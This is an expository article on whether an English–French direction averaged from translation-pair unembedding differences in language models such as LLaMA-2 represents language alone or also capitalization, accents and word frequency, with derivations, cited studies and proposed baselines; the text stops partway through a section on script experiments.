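# What English–French translation pairs measure in a language model

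## How translation pairs define an English–French direction

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Internally it works with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Researchers found regularities among such vectors well before the current models existed. In a well-known example from the word vectors of the early 2010s, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a vector that points in roughly the same direction as "queen" minus "king". The linear representation hypothesis extends this observation. It is the hypothesis that a model represents a high-level property of text, such as whether a person in it is male or female, or whether the text is in English or French, as a direction in the space of its vectors. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026)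 counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

An English–French direction is a vector that researchers compute from a list of English words and their French translations. They subtract the model's vector for each English word from its vector for the French translation, then average the differences. If the average represents only language, an engineer could use it to detect whether a model is about to write French, or to push the model toward French without changing what it writes about. But a word and its translation seldom differ only in language. They may also differ in capitalization, accents, how often they appeared in the training data, how the tokenizer splits them, and meaning. Whether the average represents language alone or also reflects these other differences depends on how researchers construct it.

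### Tokens, vectors and log-odds

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, each of which is a whole word or a piece of one. A program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA-2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Its tokenizer keeps "house" as a single token but splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess".

To predict the next token, the model first turns the whole text so far into a single vector, the context vector, written λ. In the version of LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, this is a list of 4,096 numbers. The model also holds one vector of the same length for every token it could output. These are the unembedding vectors, written γ, and they stay the same whatever the text is. A token's score is the dot product of the context vector with its unembedding vector: multiply the two lists entry by entry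 and add up the products. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum over the vocabulary:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′))

Here x is the text so far, y is the token in question, and y′ runs over all 32,000 tokens.

Now compare two candidates, "house" and "maison". The sum at the bottom is the same for both, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other. Taking the logarithm of the ratio leaves

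log [P(maison) / P(house)] = λ · γ(maison) − λ · γ(house) = λ · (γ(maison) − γ(house))

The left side is the log-odds of "maison" against "house". The vector in brackets on the right is the pair's difference vector, which is the French word's unembedding vector minus the English word's. The context vector's dot product with this difference vector should be negative after "He lives in a large" and positive after "Il habite une grande". A dot product of 0 means the two words are equally likely, and a dot product of 2 means "maison" is about 7.4 times as likely as "house".

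This identity is exact for any two tokens, related or not. "Jump" and "April" have a difference vector too, and the same formula gives their log-odds. So the algebra is not evidence that the difference between "maison" and "house" is about language. Anything that makes the model prefer one of the two words affects the log-odds through that vector. French text makes the model prefer "maison", but an English article on Paris couture, where "maison" is a trade word for a fashion house, may well do so too.

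The identity also applies only at the last step before the output. A model like LLaMA-2 computes its context vector through many layers, and Lee and colleagues point out that theory built on the softmax supports no firm conclusions about the layers below the last. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), a later treatment of the same mathematics, leaves the link to the intermediate layers for future research.

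### Concepts that can change alone

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) supplied the definitions that most later work uses to decide when a difference vector counts as a difference in language. Before then, researchers used "linear representation" for several ideas: that the differences between paired words are parallel, that a linear probe (a linear classifier trained to read a property off a model's internal vectors) can detect a concept, and that steering (adding a vector to the model's internal state) can change the concept in the output. Park and colleagues defined the terms precisely enough to prove how these ideas connect.

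A concept here is any factor of variation that can change in isolation. For example, a word can change from English to French and keep its meaning, or change from male to female and keep its language. Formally, a concept is a hidden variable W that is influenced by the context and in turn influences the next word. W takes two values in a fixed order, in this case 0 for English and 1 for French. Reversing the order flips the sign of the direction.

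Each concept has counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of outputs, Y(0) and Y(1), that are supposed to differ only in that concept. "King" and "queen" form a counterfactual pair for the concept male–female. Park and colleagues assume that the word alone determines the concept's value, so "king" always counts as male. This lets them specify a concept by listing its pairs. The list is the only definition of "English to French", so if the listed words also differ in some second respect, the formalism provides no way to distinguish that difference from the difference in language.

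Two concepts are causally separable when every combination of their values is possible, so that each can change alone. For sex and language, four words fill the grid:

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| male | king | roi |
| female | queen | reine |

Moving along a row changes the language and keeps the sex, and moving down a column does the reverse. English–French and English–Russian are not causally separable in this sense, because no word can take the French value of the first concept and the Russian value of the second.

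With counterfactual pairs in hand, the definition of a direction is short. A vector γ̄ represents the concept W if, for every counterfactual pair,

γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = α γ̄, with α > 0

The number α may vary from pair to pair, so the difference vectors may have different lengths, but they must all point the same way. Park and colleagues state this condition using a cone, the set of all positive multiples of γ̄. They exclude negative multiples because "king" minus "queen" points the opposite way from "queen" minus "king", and the sign should distinguish the two.

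Substituting this into the log-odds identity gives α times λ · γ̄ on the right side. One direction therefore predicts the choice between "house" and "maison", "king" and "roi", and every other pair on the list, up to a positive factor α specific to each pair. The averaged direction thus works as a linear probe on context vectors, which connects the parallel-differences idea to the linear probe.

Park and colleagues argue that a direction built from counterfactual pairs is in one way better than a trained probe. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe trained on French and English text could pick up this correlation and partly detect whether text is about men rather than whether it is French. A direction built from pairs such as "king" and "roi" would not, because both words refer to men and the sex cancels in the subtraction. The argument holds for any property that both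 words in a pair share, but not for a property that changes together with the language, because that difference does not cancel.

### The causal inner product

Nothing so far has involved angles, but we need them to say whether two directions are perpendicular or how well a word pair lines up with a direction. Lengths and angles come from an inner product, a rule that takes two vectors and returns a number. The ordinary dot product is the usual choice, but Park and colleagues show that it is arbitrary for unembedding vectors. If we multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by the transposed inverse of A, the dot products between context vectors and unembedding vectors stay the same, and so do the model's probabilities, but the angles among the unembedding vectors can change.

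In two dimensions, for example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. Multiplying their first coordinate by three gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are only about 37 degrees apart. If we also divide the first coordinate of the context vectors by three, the model makes exactly the same predictions as before. Training depends on the vectors only through the predictions, so it doesn't favor either set of angles. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the related point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a difference vector and a probe are lists of the same length, but a change of coordinates acts on them differently, and converting one into the other requires choosing an inner product.

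Park and colleagues use a causal inner product, which makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular. They rely on an assumption about the vocabulary to find it, because finding it by trial would require the directions of a very large number of concepts. They assume, for example, that if a token is drawn at random, with every token equally likely, learning that it is French reveals almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

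The formal version uses steering vectors. For a concept W, let λ̄(W) be the vector that raises the log-odds of W when added to a context vector and leaves every causally separable concept as it was. The assumption is that for two separable concepts W and Z, the numbers λ̄(W) · γ and λ̄(Z) · γ are statistically independent when γ belongs to a random token. (The proof needs only that they are uncorrelated.) Under this assumption, and with one further choice, the causal inner product of two vectors a and b is

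⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, a table of how their 4,096 entries vary together across the vocabulary. Using its inverse gives less weight to directions along which these vectors are widely spread.

Under this inner product, the steering vector for W is Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄(W). The covariance of the two numbers above is then γ̄(W)ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ Cov(γ) Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄(Z), which simplifies to γ̄(W)ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄(Z), the causal inner product of the two directions. Since both directions have length 1, this covariance is also a correlation. For example, if two directions have a causal inner product of 0.3, the scores of all 32,000 tokens on one concept have a correlation of 0.3 with their scores on the other.

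The "further choice" is a gap, though probably a minor one. Perpendicularity leaves d numbers in the inner product free, where d is the dimension of the space (4,096 in this model). Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing the values of these numbers. They set them all to 1, which gives the formula above.

In LLaMA-2, the estimated causal inner product makes most pairs of separable concepts nearly perpendicular. Park and colleagues were surprised that the ordinary dot product also does fairly well there. The dot product fails in Gemma-2B, a small Google model, but the causal inner product still works. Some pairs still clearly overlap, such as the lower-to-upper-case and English–French directions.

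*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique from December 2024, argues that the adjustment by covariance makes "almost everything almost orthogonal", whether or not the concepts are separable. Arithmetic supports this objection, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016. A value near zero between English–French and male–female would therefore be expected even if neither vector meant anything. Lee and colleagues also report that this objection weakened the original evidence. Values well away from zero are harder to get by chance, so *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which applied the method to 28 language pairs in three newer models, concentrates on those. A near-zero cosine between the English–French direction and some other property is thus weak evidence that the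 two are independent, while a large overlap needs an explanation.

### The recipe and its word list

Parallelism is never exact in a trained model, so Park and colleagues estimate the direction by averaging. They did this for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. Twenty-two follow the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a standard collection of word relations such as singular and plural or country and capital. Four are the language pairs English–French, French–German, French–Spanish and German–Spanish. The last pairs frequent words with less frequent synonyms, such as "bad" with "terrible".

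For English–French the list has 46 translation pairs, that is, pairs of an English and a French word treated as the same word in two languages. ChatGPT-4 wrote them. Park and colleagues used only words that are single tokens in LLaMA-2, since a word in two pieces has no unembedding vector of its own. They took the difference vector of each pair, averaged over the list, and divided the result by its length under the causal inner product:

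γ̃ = (1/46) Σ [γ(French wordᵢ) − γ(English wordᵢ)]

γ̄ = γ̃ / √⟨γ̃, γ̃⟩

The second line gives the English–French direction. Because normalization happens only once, at the end, a pair with a long difference vector influences the direction more than a pair with a short one.

An average of differences equals a difference of averages, so γ̃ is the mean of the 46 French vectors minus the mean of the 46 English ones. Shuffling the French words so that "avril" is paired with an unrelated English word would leave the direction unchanged. Using translations ensures that the two lists cover roughly the same things, so the topics of the words mostly cancel. It doesn't ensure that the lists match in spelling or word frequency, and any overall difference between them remains in γ̃.

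The same paper contains another set of translations, which is easy to confuse with the 46 pairs. It comes from word2word, a public bilingual dictionary. Park and colleagues took the word pairs in which each word is the other's top-ranked translation, such as "house" and "maison", and again kept only single tokens. They then searched Wikipedia for passages in which one of these words comes next, and collected 209 English and 231 French contexts. They used these passages to test whether the finished direction separates English from French text, and did not use the dictionary pairs to define it.

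Marinov and colleagues define the directions for English, French, German and Spanish with word2word pairs, and use Google Translate for Dutch, Swedish, Portuguese and Italian. They work with three models, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. "The English–French direction" therefore refers to several vectors, each tied to a model and a word list. The choice of word list has affected similar results before. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reached a reported 75% on one analogy test but scored below 30% on the Bigger Analogy Test Set.

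Marinov and colleagues also describe translations more cautiously than Park and colleagues do. They call them "approximate counterfactual pairs" and a practical proxy for an ideal intervention on language, while Park and colleagues simply write that they use words and their translations as counterfactual pairs.

### The leave-one-out test

Any list of word pairs has an average difference vector, even if the pairs are unrelated. To find out whether the averages reflect a shared direction, Park and colleagues tested whether each pair lines up with the direction that the other pairs define. For English–French, they set one pair aside, computed the direction from the remaining 45, and projected the held-out pair's difference vector onto it with the causal inner product. They repeated this for each pair.

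Leaving the pair out of the average is essential with so short a list. Suppose the 46 difference vectors had the same length and pointed in unrelated directions. Each would still contribute a forty-sixth of the average, so its cosine with that average would be about 1/√46, or 0.15. That is over nine times the typical cosine between random directions in this space, and it could be mistaken for evidence of a shared direction. Leaving the pair out removes this spurious alignment.

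For comparison, Park and colleagues projected the differences of 100,000 random word pairs onto the same direction. For the test of countries and capitals, their poster lists "chairs" minus "happy", "April" minus "jump" and "volcano" minus "wrote" as examples of random pairs, and "Paris" minus "France" and "Tokyo" minus "Japan" as examples of true pairs. A random pair is as likely to come up in one order as in the other, so the random projections centre on zero by construction, and the comparison depends on how far from zero the true pairs fall.

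They fall well to the right for nearly every concept, including English–French. In their main text, Park and colleagues name one exception, the relation between a thing and its part, so 26 of the 27 concepts passed. In their appendix, they write less precisely that "some concepts, such as" thing–part are not encoded. They judged the results by looking at histograms, so the count depends slightly on who reads them. Marinov and colleagues repeated the test with their own pairs and again found a pronounced shift to the right for English–French in Qwen3-4B, and a weaker one for Dutch–Swedish.

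This is good evidence that translation pairs share a direction, and that a different list and a newer model also yield one. It is much weaker evidence about what the direction represents. The held-out pair comes from the same list as the others, so it is likely to share the list's other regularities. If the French words in a list tended to be rarer tokens than the English ones, a held-out pair would tend to show that difference too, and would score well partly for that reason. Comparison with random pairs cannot reveal this, because random pairs have no consistent difference. Two of the other concepts that passed are lower case to upper case and frequent to infrequent, so capitalization and word frequency also have shared directions in the same space. A direction computed from a list of translations could reflect them as well as language.

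Marinov and colleagues take the consistency of their results across language pairs and models as a sign that lexical artifacts are not the whole explanation. That seems right up to a point, but a confound can be as consistent as language itself. A confound is a property that differs between the paired words along with the language, and so enters the direction. French spelling, for example, is the same for every model.

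Park and colleagues illustrate English–French with the pair "April" and "avril", which differ in more than language. English capitalizes the names of months and French does not, so going from one word to the other changes both language and capitalization. In the grid of kings and queens, the comparable step would be from "king" to "reine", which changes both language and gender. "April" is also a common first name in English, and it probably appeared far more often than "avril" in LLaMA-2's training data. One such pair has little effect on an average over 46 pairs, but we still need to know how much of that average comes from language and how much from differences like these.

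## Separating language from the properties that come with it

### Three readings of the direction

An English–French direction can be read in at least three ways. On the abstract reading, the model has a direction that represents French as opposed to English, and averaging the 46 pairs recovers it with almost no contribution from capital letters, accents or word frequency. On the bundle reading, the model has no such direction. French tokens tend to be rarer than English ones, to have accents more often and to begin with a capital less often, and the average is just the sum of these tendencies. On the contamination reading, a language direction exists, but the average mixes it with other properties, and researchers can remove at least some of them.

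The readings differ in what they predict when researchers change one thing at a time:

| Change | Abstract reading | Bundle reading | Contamination reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only pairs that agree in capitals, accents and frequency | The average stays the same | The average shrinks toward zero as more properties agree | The average changes, but what is left still separates French from English |
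| Strip the accents from a French text | Its score along the direction stays the same | Its score moves toward English by the accents' share of the bundle | Its score moves somewhat and stays on the French side |
| Steer an English text with the direction | The output turns French and changes in no other way | The output shifts toward rare, accented, lower-case tokens, French or not | The output turns French with side effects, which fade once researchers clean the vector |

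The leave-one-out test does not help to choose between them, because on all three readings a held-out pair should line up with the rest.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested a similar choice in four Llama and Gemma models. They looked for units that respond mainly to one language, where a unit is either a neuron or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as a few active features from a large set). They reasoned that a unit for abstract language identity should still respond mainly to that language when its script changes. They rewrote Hindi, Russian, Chinese and other languages in Latin letters and identified the units again. Of all the units found with either script, typically fewer than 30% were found with both. This is evidence against the abstract reading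 for those languages. It is weaker evidence about French, which they did not include, because French and English share an alphabet, and Spanish, the one other Latin-script language in the comparison, kept more of its units.

*How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports a result that seems to favor the abstract reading, but its conclusion is too strong for French. The paper trained linear probes to tell languages apart and compared the resulting directions with the model's output tokens, labeled by Unicode characters. The match was very low for French, Spanish and German, and the paper concluded that models do not separate languages by surface features of tokens. Unicode characters hardly distinguish French tokens from English ones, however, so a low match is expected under every reading. The comparison also does not test frequency or capitalization.

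### Which properties belong to French

One could object that French can't be separated from its words and their spelling. On this view, a vector that reflects French vocabulary and spelling reflects French itself, so it is a mistake to call these properties confounds. Two kinds of text show how far this objection applies.

A French sentence without its accents is badly spelled, but it is still French. In "Le probleme a ete regle cet ete" (the problem was settled this summer), a French reader can quickly see that the first "ete" means "been" and the second "summer". Most French words have only one accent pattern, according to *Decision Lists for Lexical Ambiguity Resolution*, a work on restoring missing accents automatically. In its sample, all 330 cases of "cout" were "coût" (cost). "Cote", one of the exceptions, stood for "côté" (side) in 69% of cases, "côte" (coast or rib) in 28%, and "cote"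 or "coté" in the rest. Accents therefore carry some information about which word the writer meant.

An English sentence can be full of French loanwords, as in "The fiancée of the maître d'hôtel wore a décolleté dress to the première." Five of its words have accents and nearly all its content words come from French, but the sentence is English because its grammar is English, as are "the", "of", "wore" and "to". Verma and colleagues give a milder example, "the magnitude of liberty", which combines Latin-derived nouns with Germanic function words.

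Accents are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for French. This suggests applying the idea of causal separability to the properties that accompany a language, so that a property counts as a confound if it can change while the language stays the same. Accents are a confound by this criterion. So are capitalization, since a French text in block letters is still French, and token frequency in the training data.

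Vocabulary is harder to separate from language. A writer can borrow single content words without changing language, so a word's origin is a confound too. But if every word of a French text were replaced, down to "le" and "de", the text would no longer be French. The separation is hardest for isolated words like those in a translation pair, which have no grammar around them. "Maison" counts as French there only because French speakers use that form for a house, so subtracting everything about the form would leave nothing to call French. The language part of a difference vector therefore has to include the fact that a form belongs to the French vocabulary, and researchers should subtract only properties that can change without changing the language.

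A model may also separate a language from its accompanying properties differently than a human reader would. When Verma and colleagues shuffled the words within sentences, many languages kept most of their units, with overlaps often above 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and others with distinctive scripts. These units evidently depend much more on which words are present than on grammar. An English sentence with many French loanwords could therefore score as more French in a model than an English speaker would judge it to be.

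Researchers already have material for testing this. *Are Language Models Borrowing-Blind?* (2025) evaluated whether models can identify loanwords in ten languages, including French. It used sentences in which annotators had replaced the loanword with a native alternative, such as "franquia" for "franchise" in Portuguese. The two versions of each sentence are in the same language and differ only in the origin of a word. If the abstract reading is right, both versions of a French sentence should score about the same along an English–French direction.

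### What averaging removes

The readings are easier to compare in an equation. Number the translation pairs i = 1, 2, …, n and the accompanying properties k = 1, 2, …, and write the difference vector of pair i as

dᵢ = ℓ + Σₖ xᵢₖ pₖ + εᵢ

The language term ℓ is the step from English to French that all pairs share. For pair i, xᵢₖ is the French word's value of property k minus the English word's. For example, if the property is having an initial capital (1 for yes, 0 for no), xᵢₖ is −1 for "April" and "avril" and 0 for "house" and "maison". The vector pₖ is the effect of raising property k by one unit, and the noise εᵢ is whatever is specific to pair i.

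This is a simplification. It assumes that the effects of the properties add up, and that the language step has the same length in every pair, which Park and colleagues' definition does not require. The term ℓ also absorbs any shared difference that nobody has thought to list as a property. But the equation is good enough to show what the average contains:

γ̃ = ℓ + Σₖ x̄ₖ pₖ + ε̄

where x̄ₖ is the mean of xᵢₖ over the list and ε̄ is the mean of the noise. The abstract reading amounts to the claim that the middle term is close to zero. On the bundle reading ℓ is close to zero, and on the contamination reading neither is.

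Only the noise gets smaller as the list grows. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, give the example of "king" and "queen". Queen is also a band, so the word appears in many contexts where "king" does not, and the difference between the two vectors reflects music as well as sex. If such quirks are unrelated across pairs, they mostly cancel in the average, and the length of ε̄ falls in proportion to 1/√n. With 46 pairs it is about 15% of the typical length for a single pair, and with 460 it would be under 5%. In Drozd and colleagues' tests, averaging over many pairs instead of relying on one raised the accuracy of GloVe vectors on the Bigger Analogy Test Set from 28.1% to 34.4%.

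The mean x̄ₖ does not fall as the list gets longer. If 13% of the pairs lose a capital letter, about 13% will also lose one in a list ten times as long that is made the same way. A longer list gives a more precise estimate of the same mixture.

Researchers have also found this mixture outside translation. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes a direction for age built from pairs of image descriptions such as "a young woman" and "an old man". Moving along it also changed the gender of the person in the picture. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which the second difference almost always accompanies the intended one. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On contradictions, the models almost always answered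 "contradiction" when they succeeded and "entailment" when they failed, so a vector meant to separate success from failure mostly captured a preference between the two labels. Using the first principal component (the direction of greatest spread) instead of the difference of means did not help.

The usual remedy is to balance the data. The examples for an age direction need to include old women and young men, and an English–French list could include more pairs such as "house" and "maison", where neither word is capitalized. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that imbalances in topic, style or length can remain even after researchers have tried to correct them. Balancing is also possible only if suitable examples exist.

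### Varying and constant properties

Capitalization is a varying property because it differs in some pairs and not in others. Suppose that 6 of the 46 English words lose a capital in French, and that this is the only accompanying property. The other 40 difference vectors then average to ℓ plus a little noise, and the 6 average to ℓ − p plus more noise. The first average estimates ℓ without the effect of capitalization, and subtracting the second average from the first gives an estimate of p.

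Linear regression does the same for several properties at once. For each of the 4,096 coordinates of the difference vectors, it finds the constant and the multiples of xᵢₖ that best fit the pairs. Together, the constants estimate ℓ, the difference vector expected from a pair that agrees in every listed property. Here the noise in the estimate of ℓ is 1/√40 of a single pair's, or 0.16, only slightly more than the 0.15 for the plain average. The estimate of p is noisier, at about 0.44, because only six pairs inform it. So 46 pairs are enough to remove capitalization from the direction, but not to measure its effect well.

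Regression works less well when the difference in a property varies from pair to pair but is never zero. If every French word in a list were rarer than its English partner, the regression would have to extrapolate to a pair of equal frequency, and the result would depend on the effect of frequency staying linear down to a difference of zero.

It does not work at all for a constant property, which differs by the same amount c in every pair. The equation becomes

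dᵢ = (ℓ + c p) + εᵢ

and the data reveal only the sum in brackets. Choose any vector v, replace ℓ by ℓ + c v and p by p − v, and the sum is unchanged, since the added c v and the subtracted c v cancel. Every split between language and the property fits every pair equally well. More pairs do not help, and neither does a better statistical method. The main property of this kind is the language's share of the training data, which is the same for every French word on the list.

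An invented example shows how much the distinction matters. Let the language axis and the property's axis be perpendicular and of equal length, 1, and ignore the noise. Losing a capital in 6 of 46 pairs adds −6/46, or −0.13, of the capital axis to the average, which is therefore (1, −0.13). Its cosine with the language axis is

1 / √(1 + 0.13²) ≈ 0.99

or an angle of about 7 degrees. A constant property with c = 1 gives the average (1, 1) instead, and a cosine of

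1 / √(1 + 1²) ≈ 0.71

which is 45 degrees. Half of the direction's squared length now has nothing to do with language. With three such properties, all perpendicular to one another, the cosine drops to 0.5.

This result assumes that losing a capital moves a word as far as changing its language does. If it moved a word five times as far, six pairs would be enough to bring the cosine down to 0.84. The effect of pairs like "April" and "avril" therefore depends on how many there are and how far losing the capital moves a word. Researchers can measure both from the list, but for a constant property they would need a comparison outside it.

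Serbian makes it possible to separate script from language, because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Regression cannot separate the two in a list of English and Russian words, because each language always appears in the same script. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) compared the sparse-autoencoder features that Serbian sentences activate in each alphabet. The features had a similarity of 0.58 when the same sentence was written in both scripts. Unrelated sentences in the two scripts averaged about 0.28, compared with 0.19 for unrelated sentences in different languages, even though the tokenizer shares no tokens between the scripts. The features therefore reflect something common to Serbian in both scripts.

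Script also has its own effect. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) reports that linear probes can distinguish the native-script and Latin-script versions of the same sentences almost perfectly in a model's later layers. A researcher could estimate a vector for script within one language and subtract it from the direction between two other languages, assuming that a change of script has the same effect in both cases. This method can't isolate the effect of a language's share of the training data, because each language has only one share within a given model.

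### Why the matching drops out of the average

One might hope that the translations themselves guard against such confounds, since each French word faces an English word with the same meaning. But shuffling the French words leaves the average unchanged, and the proof is short. Let e₁, …, eₙ be the English words, f₁, …, fₙ the French ones, and π any reassignment that gives each English word exactly one French word. Then

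(1/n) Σ [γ(f_π(i)) − γ(eᵢ)] = (1/n) Σ γ(f_π(i)) − (1/n) Σ γ(eᵢ) = (1/n) Σ γ(fᵢ) − (1/n) Σ γ(eᵢ)

The first step splits the sum in two. The second holds because π only reorders the French vectors, which doesn't change their sum.

Drozd and colleagues write their average directly in this form, as the mean of one class of words minus the mean of the other. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) states the same equality for the vectors inside a model's layers, provided all pairs have equal weight. The proof applies to Park and colleagues' direction, but it would fail if researchers scaled each difference vector to length 1 before averaging, because a difference vector's original length depends on which words are paired.

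*Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) finds a relation's direction by fitting the flat boundary that best divides all source words from all target words, then taking the direction perpendicular to it. It uses this method because the differences between the words in true pairs were far from parallel, with a mean cosine of at most 0.11.

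The proof implies that the mean projection of the 46 difference vectors onto the direction computed from all of them equals the length of γ̃ for every possible matching, even a wrong one. Leaving out the held-out pair changes this somewhat. Mismatched words usually lie further apart, which lowers the mean score, but the extra squared distance is divided by 45 before it is subtracted. A list that matched "April" with "maison" and "house" with "roi" would therefore probably also show a shift to the right in the leave-one-out test.

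Correct matching still matters because it keeps the topics balanced while researchers draw up the lists and because it affects the individual pairs. Whatever the vectors share about houses cancels in γ(maison) − γ(house), but it remains in γ(roi) − γ(house), along with whatever γ(roi) contains about kings. These leftovers cancel in the average over the whole shuffled list, though they remain in the individual differences. Park and colleagues' definition requires every pair to point the same way, so the average is not enough to show that the definition is met.

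### Shuffled translations as a baseline

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, introduced two measures that separate these claims. Offset concentration is the average cosine between the difference vectors of every two different pairs in a relation. It is high when the start words lie in one region of the space and the end words in another, even if the words are matched incorrectly. Pairing consistency tests whether correct matching makes the difference vectors more parallel than incorrect matching does. Fournier and colleagues keep the start words in place, shuffle the end words so that no true pair remains, and recompute the cosines. The score is the probability that a cosine from the true pairs exceeds one from the shuffled pairs, averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 0.5 means that the matching makes no difference, and 1 means that the cosines from the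 true pairs are always higher.

They applied both measures to the Bigger Analogy Test Set, using word vectors trained on Google News:

| Type of relation | Example | Concentration, true pairs | Concentration, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student, students | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | bake, baker | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| World knowledge | Athens, Greece | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
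| Word meaning | sofa, couch | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

For world knowledge, shuffling leaves 86% of the concentration in place. The differences between countries and capitals are parallel mostly because countries are in one region of the vector space and capitals are in another, and matching Greece with Athens adds little. Pairs from mismatched categories of world knowledge, which express no relation, scored 0.260, higher than the true pairs. Shuffling has a larger effect on inflection, where it removes more than half of the concentration. In the token vectors of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, pairing consistency was only 0.651 for inflection and 0.513 for world knowledge.

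When Fournier and colleagues drew both words of every pair at random, the concentration was 0.000. Park and colleagues used essentially the same baseline for the English–French direction, although they cite both Fournier and colleagues and Drozd and colleagues to support taking averages. This baseline is weak because any two lists with different centers would beat it, including a list of English verbs and a list of French nouns.

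Shuffled translations would make a stronger baseline. Researchers could keep the same 46 English and 46 French words, pair each English word with a French word that is not its translation, and compute the 1,035 cosines among the new difference vectors with the causal inner product. They would then compare these with the 1,035 cosines from the true pairs and repeat the procedure for many shuffles. Both sets contain the same words, so any overall difference between the English and French lists, including frequency and capitalization, is present in both. If pairing consistency were near 0.5, the English–French direction would be no more than the gap between the centers of the two word lists. A score well above 0.5 would show that the difference between an English word and its translation is more consistent than the difference between an English word and a mismatched French word. The Bigger Analogy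 Test Set contains no translations, so the figures in the table do not indicate which result to expect.

Even a high score would not show what the step from "house" to "maison" consists of. If another property changes in the same way in every pair, it is also part of that step and would pass the test too. To detect such a property, researchers need pairs in which it changes but the language does not. Park and colleagues' list of frequent and infrequent English synonyms already provides such pairs for word frequency.

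## Alphabet, accents and capital letters

Languages can differ in their script, such as Latin or Cyrillic, and in their spelling conventions, the rules for accents and capitals within one script. English and Russian differ in both. English and French share the Latin script, so no pair on an English–French list differs in script, and script adds nothing to the average. Their spelling conventions do differ. French uses letters such as é, è, à and ç, which English has only in loanwords like "café". French also writes months, weekdays and the names of languages without capitals, so "April" becomes "avril", "Monday" becomes "lundi" and "French" becomes "français".

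Many translation pairs, such as "house" and "maison", don't differ in capitalization or accents. When a pair does differ, the French word nearly always loses a capital or gains an accent, so these changes add up in the average over pairs instead of canceling.

### How capitalization overlaps with language

Park and colleagues computed a lower-to-upper-case direction from 34 pairs such as "always" and "Always". It overlaps with the directions for English–French, French–German and German–Spanish, but not with French–Spanish. They suggest that this is because French and Spanish have similar rules for capitals, while English and German each follow different rules (German capitalizes all nouns). The example pairs in their paper fit this explanation. French "ami" (friend) gains a capital in German "Freund", German "Arbeit" (work) loses one in Spanish "trabajo", and French "année" (year) and Spanish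 "año" are both lowercase. Marinov and colleagues found a similar association between capitalization and the directions that involve German in Qwen3-4B, and also attribute it to spelling conventions.

The explanation is plausible, but the published heatmap shows only absolute values and so cannot confirm it. If lost capitals cause the overlap, its sign should be negative for English–French and German–Spanish and positive for French–German. Word frequency would instead push the English–French value toward positive. "Always" is probably a rarer token than "always", and French tokens are probably rarer than English ones in LLaMA-2's training data, so both directions would point toward rarer tokens. Anyone who reruns the published code could check the sign.

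It is also unclear whether the overlap comes from the word list. "Always", "always", "Toujours" and "toujours" show that language and capitalization can each change alone, so the two concepts are causally separable and their causal inner product should be zero. Pairs such as "April" and "avril" could make it nonzero by adding some capitalization to the language direction. But the inner product also assumes that a random token's language reveals almost nothing about its other properties. This could be wrong, because a German token is probably more likely than a French one to start with a capital. If so, some overlap would remain even if no pair on the list changed its capitals.

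Park and colleagues describe the overlap as "non-trivial" but give no numbers in their text. If it were 0.2, for example, capitalization would account for only 4% (0.2²) of the direction's squared length, and removing it would turn the direction by about 12 degrees.

Even a small overlap should have a side effect on steering, however. Adding the steering vector Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄ to the context vector with strength α changes the log-odds of "King" against "king" by

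α ⟨γ̄, γ(King) − γ(king)⟩

If the difference between "King" and "king" lies along the capitalization direction, an overlap of 0.2 means that steering toward French changes the log-odds between the two words by a fifth as much as steering toward capitals at the same strength. In their main text, Park and colleagues show that a language vector does not affect the choice between "King" and "king", but that vector is French–Spanish, the only one of their four language directions without the overlap. The other three are in an appendix.

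### Changing the script and keeping the language

Several 2026 studies have used experiments on script to test how closely a model ties a language to its written form. Such experiments cannot measure a confound in the English–French direction, because both languages use the same script.

For the comparison of scripts in the previous section, Verma and colleagues used eleven languages from FLORES+, a collection of the same sentences in many languages. They used a transliteration program to write the text in Latin letters (romanize it), once with diacritics (marks on letters, such as accents) and once without. For each neuron, they measured how often it was active on tokens of each language, rescaled the eleven rates to add up to 1, and computed their entropy, which is low when a few languages account for most of the activity. Among the neurons that were active often enough, they classed the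 1% with the lowest entropy as language-associated.

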